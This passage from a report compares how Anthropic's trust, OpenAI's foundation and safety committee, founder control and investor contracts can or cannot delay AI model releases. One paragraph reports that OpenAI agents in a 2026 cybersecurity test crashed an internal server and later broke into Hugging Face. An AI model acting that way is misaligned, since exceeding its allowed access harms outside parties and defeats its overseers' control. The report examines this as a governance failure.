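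The trustees can't directly dismiss Amodei or cancel a launch. They would have to persuade the directors to do it, or replace them with directors who would. The board can act faster, because it can tell Amodei to wait and dismiss him if he refuses. thezvi thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety, so its members might not see a reason to intervene in time.

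### How founders and employees can override the trust

Critics doubted the trust's independence long before the listing. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish it, and that Anthropic had published too little to show otherwise. In June, Fortune (2026) described a structure under which a supermajority of investors could end the trust.

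The new share classes appear to have moved that power towards insiders. thezvi concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The employees would probably do so through their Class E shares, which vote only on special matters. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) relays an earlier report that they would serve as tie-breakers on some corporate issues.

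If the trust's directors blocked a model that the founders wanted to sell, the founders would need employees' support to weaken the trust. Most employees would probably lose money from a long delay. But according to thezvi, Anthropic allocates Class E votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares employees have pledged to charity. The people with the most votes would then have less of their own money at stake, although they might still want their charities to receive more.

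The founders have a similar mixture of motives. They have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Investors can't outvote them under the share structure, but the founders may still care about the share price.

### OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee

The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation received about 26% of the commercial company in the October 2025 restructuring, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). Its control comes from a separate block of Class N stock, which gives it the sole right to appoint the company's directors. (Anthropic also has Class N shares, but they have no votes.) OpenAI also needs the foundation's consent to create other shares that can vote on directors, except for some Class B stock, so a new investor can't simply negotiate for a say in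 who runs the company.

The foundation's power over releases belongs to its Safety and Security Committee. Under the memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI, the committee can require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models". It can do so even when a model is below the risk thresholds that would normally hold it back. The committee therefore has more authority than the Safety Advisory Group, whose recommendations OpenAI's leadership can reject.

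The memorandum also requires the commercial company's board to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigned against the restructuring, considers this the most important of the 20 concessions that California and Delaware obtained. But OpenAI hasn't said publicly what it counts as a safety issue, so a director could argue that the length of a test is a scheduling matter and that the rule doesn't apply.

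Investors wanted the restructuring, but the final version protects the foundation's power to overrule them. The memorandum traces the committee's authority to a board resolution of 15 September 2024, more than a year before the restructuring, and describes its approval right as "consistent with current practice". The restructuring made that authority harder to remove. OpenAI needed the two attorneys general not to object, and they used that leverage to get the committee's authority into agreements with the states. Delaware's attorney general also confirmed that the committee could stop a new product, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).

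California can take a dispute over the memorandum to court in San Francisco, and OpenAI can't end the agreement without the state's written consent. The foundation must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or gives up its sole right to choose directors. This gives the state time to sue, but not a veto. Delaware obtained a similar right to advance notice of significant governance changes, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

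OpenAI's planned listing could lead to changes in these arrangements. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, told Fortune he wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement because the company's structure was hurting its valuation. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the foundation's shares and the committee's contractual rights would survive a listing.

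### Founder control at other labs

Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of Meta's votes through shares that carry ten votes each. Elon Musk controls SpaceX, and The Straits Times reported that its listing concentrated power in him. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold roughly half the votes. All three companies can therefore ignore most investors who want a model sooner. None has an outside body like Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's foundation that could overrule the founders if they wanted to rush a release.

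Founder control also protects managers from investors who want more caution. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns about children's safety. It had spent years resisting shareholder activists who tried to raise the subject at its annual meetings. Those shareholders were right to see a problem, but they didn't have the votes to make Zuckerberg deal with it. A shareholder who wanted Meta to test its AI models for longer would face the same obstacle.

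Anthropic spreads the power to overrule investors on a release among seven people, so the decision depends less on one person's judgement. But the seven left OpenAI together and have worked together for years, so they may disagree less often than seven independent directors would.

### What public-benefit status lets directors do

Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are public benefit corporations under Delaware law. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in the company's charter. Anthropic warned investors that this duty could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, even when doing so hurt investors in the near term.

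Directors of an ordinary company, like those of a public-benefit corporation, can usually delay a product. Courts rarely second-guess them if they can say that a dangerous release would hurt the company in the long run. Public-benefit status matters more when caution helps everyone except the shareholders, for example when a lab decides not to release a profitable model whose victims could never trace the harm to the lab.

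Delaware law protects directors' decisions about how to balance safety and profit if the directors were informed, had no conflict of interest, and didn't choose something that no person of sound judgement would approve. Owning shares isn't by itself a conflict. Directors who own shares can therefore put safety ahead of profit or, as long as they consider safety, give it very little weight.

Only shareholders can sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance interests. They need to hold at least 2% of the company's shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offer price, about 24,100 shares would have been enough. At OpenAI's $852 billion valuation in March 2026, 2% was worth about $17 billion. Members of the public can sue over an injury under other laws, but they can't sue because the directors gave their interests too little weight.

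A shareholder could use such a lawsuit to demand longer safety tests or to object to a delay. Either suit would probably fail because courts defer to directors. An investor who objected to a safety delay at OpenAI would have an even weaker case, since its directors aren't allowed to consider investors' financial interests when they decide on safety.

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), by the trust's designers in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes the trust as a supplement to public-benefit status, meant to make up for what that status leaves out. Without the trust, investors and founders would choose everyone responsible for balancing investors' interests against the public benefit. A company can also give up the status, as xAI did in 2024.

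### Whether anyone has used these powers

OpenAI's committee has delayed models, according to its chair, Zico Kolter. Not For Private Gain reports that he testified in Musk's lawsuit that there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said requests for more information had held up other models too, and that nobody had resisted. A jury decided the case in May 2026, so he can't have been referring to Astra or GPT-6.1 Astra.

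Kolter's sworn testimony is the best evidence that a body outside management has affected a release at a frontier lab, though he was describing his own committee's work. He didn't name the models or say how long they were delayed. The lack of resistance could mean that OpenAI's managers respect the committee, or that it asked only for delays they didn't mind.

The committee's part in the events of summer 2026 is less clear. On 27 June, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity by its agents to a cybersecurity test but advised that stopping the test "was not required". After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company repaired it and resumed testing three days later. The agents then broke into Hugging Face. No public evidence shows that anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings. The committee's mandate covers model development as well as deployment, but a committee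 that mostly reviews finished models could easily miss a danger during testing.

OpenAI has said the committee is overseeing its investigation of the incident. Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee has the means to do this well, because its members are part-time directors and there was no public sign that it had dedicated staff. Kolter was also the only foundation director who didn't sit on the commercial company's board, so the others would have to overrule a company they also help run. The agreements required a second such director by late October 2026, but OpenAI hadn't named one by September.

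Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer in 2025 that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because no one had seen it impose its values on the company. Kolter's later testimony counts against the strongest version of this criticism, but two delays of unknown length don't show that the committee could stop a flagship model for a year against the wishes of managers, employees and investors. OpenAI's old board had clear authority to dismiss Altman in November 2023, but it took him back within days.

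Neither Anthropic's trust nor its board is publicly known to have stopped a release. Anthropic's managers announced its decisions to hold back models and training, as OpenAI's managers did for its pauses in 2026. The trust may still influence releases, because managers may avoid proposing one they expect its directors to reject. But nobody has yet seen what happens at Anthropic when the trust's directors and the founders disagree about a release.

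### What investors can do without votes

Anthropic's board can delay a model without Google's permission. Google's stake in the company was worth roughly $135 billion at Anthropic's May valuation, according to Nolan (2026), but it carries no ordinary votes. The board can't make Google finance the next model, however. Google can hold back the part of its promised investment that depends on milestones. It also supplies computing power to Anthropic, and could refuse to add capacity beyond its contracts or charge more for it.

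Public investors can sell their shares. On 14 and 15 September 2026, after Amodei called for slower development, the Nasdaq 100 lost more than $600 billion in value as traders worried that labs would buy fewer chips, according to Hindustan Times. Shares recovered after he and Altman stressed that their companies wouldn't invest less, though enthusiasm for a Meta product also helped. Neither man faced a shareholder vote, but both had reason to reassure the market because their companies were trying to raise money.

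Investors can also pay less for shares in a company whose directors might put the public first. Before Anthropic's listing, Axios suggested that some would. If the share price had been 5% lower, Anthropic would have raised about $4 billion less from the $81.3 billion sale. But it sold the shares above its original price range. Investors may have liked its growth enough to overlook its governance structure, or may not have expected that structure to cost them much.

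### Funding designs meant to reduce the pressure

OpenAI's profit cap was the best-known attempt to limit what investors could gain. From 2019, the company's first investors could earn up to 100 times their money, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. Microsoft's projected return of $92 billion on its $13 billion investment implies a cap of about seven times.

A cap changes an investor's incentives only when the company does extremely well. Suppose an investor put in $1 billion, with returns capped at seven times that amount, and a delay would reduce the company's value by 10%. If the stake was worth $3 billion, the investor would lose $300 million, the same as without a cap. If the stake would have been worth $20 billion without the cap, the investor would receive $7 billion with or without the delay. The cap therefore gave investors less reason to oppose a delay if OpenAI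 became as valuable as it hoped, but not while it was struggling to raise money.

OpenAI's restructuring removed the cap on investors' returns and gave the foundation a stake now worth close to $200 billion. A 10% fall in OpenAI's value would cost the foundation about $20 billion that it could otherwise give away. The rule that directors may consider only the mission in safety decisions therefore has to restrain the foundation's financial interest as well as the investors'.

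Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, started Safe Superintelligence in 2024 to avoid commercial deadlines. The company planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligent system. Investors gave it $1 billion that year and another $2 billion in 2025, at a valuation of about $32 billion. With no customers, it loses no sales by waiting, but it depends entirely on investors, who could eventually lose patience. The $3 billion it raised would cover only about 16 days of the computing payments that Anthropic owes over the next year.

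The Chinese lab DeepSeek grew with funding from High-Flyer, a hedge fund run by its founder, Liang Wenfeng. It had no outside investors when it released the models that made it famous in early 2025. Yet it was one of the labs that still had no published safety framework in July 2026. A lab without investor pressure has more freedom to be careful, but whether it uses that freedom depends on its owner.

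### Terms that would allow for a safety delay

Investors and labs could also write safety terms into their contracts. No public contract between them does this, but the terms wouldn't be hard to draft.

The simplest exception would extend a deadline whenever a safety finding stopped a release. If a lab had to reach a sales target by 31 December and a failed test held back its model for 90 days, the deadline would move to the end of March. Lenders could make a similar exception for revenue conditions. On $1 billion of Anthropic's notes to Broadcom, for example, an exception that kept the interest rate at 9% instead of 13% would save the lab about $40 million a year.

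Such a term would also make it easier for a lab to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. Karnofsky described heavy pressure on Anthropic to find that its models hadn't, and a contract that paused payment deadlines would relieve whatever part of that pressure came from them.

Investors would want something in return for an extension, though the price might be modest. Suppose a lab can require an investor to keep a promised $10 billion available for 90 extra days, during which the money earns 4% a year instead of the 10% it could earn elsewhere. Using the extension would cost the investor about $148 million. If there is a one-in-five chance that the lab will use it, the expected cost is about $30 million, or 0.3% of the investment.

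An extension costs the investor much more if the lab is in trouble. Suppose the lab's shares have fallen 30% below the agreed price when the original deadline arrives. The investor could then walk away, but an extension may force it to pay $10 billion for shares worth $7 billion. A lab in that position would also be the most tempted to claim it had found a safety problem, since that would give it three more months to meet its sales target.

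The contract could limit this abuse by requiring an outside evaluator to confirm the finding, capping all extensions at six months, and ending the extension if the lab sold the model to anyone. It could also reset the share price after a delay, which would protect the investor from overpaying but remove the fixed price that makes the promise most valuable to a struggling lab.

An investor could instead pay an instalment after outside testers have had access to a model for, say, eight weeks. The length of access is easy to verify, and OpenAI's testers said they lacked time in 2025. Holmström and Milgrom's warning applies too, because the lab might provide eight weeks of access to a weak version of the model. Paying for a passed test would be worse, since it would reward the lab for choosing an easy test.

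These terms would do little about rivalry, because they would not win back customers who had switched to a competitor during the delay. They would be most useful to a lab that was short of cash and close to a deadline, but that lab would also have the least power to demand them. Anthropic had more bargaining power in 2026, when strategic investors accepted shares without ordinary votes and public investors bought shares that the founders could outvote. It could probably have obtained a 90-day extension if it had asked.
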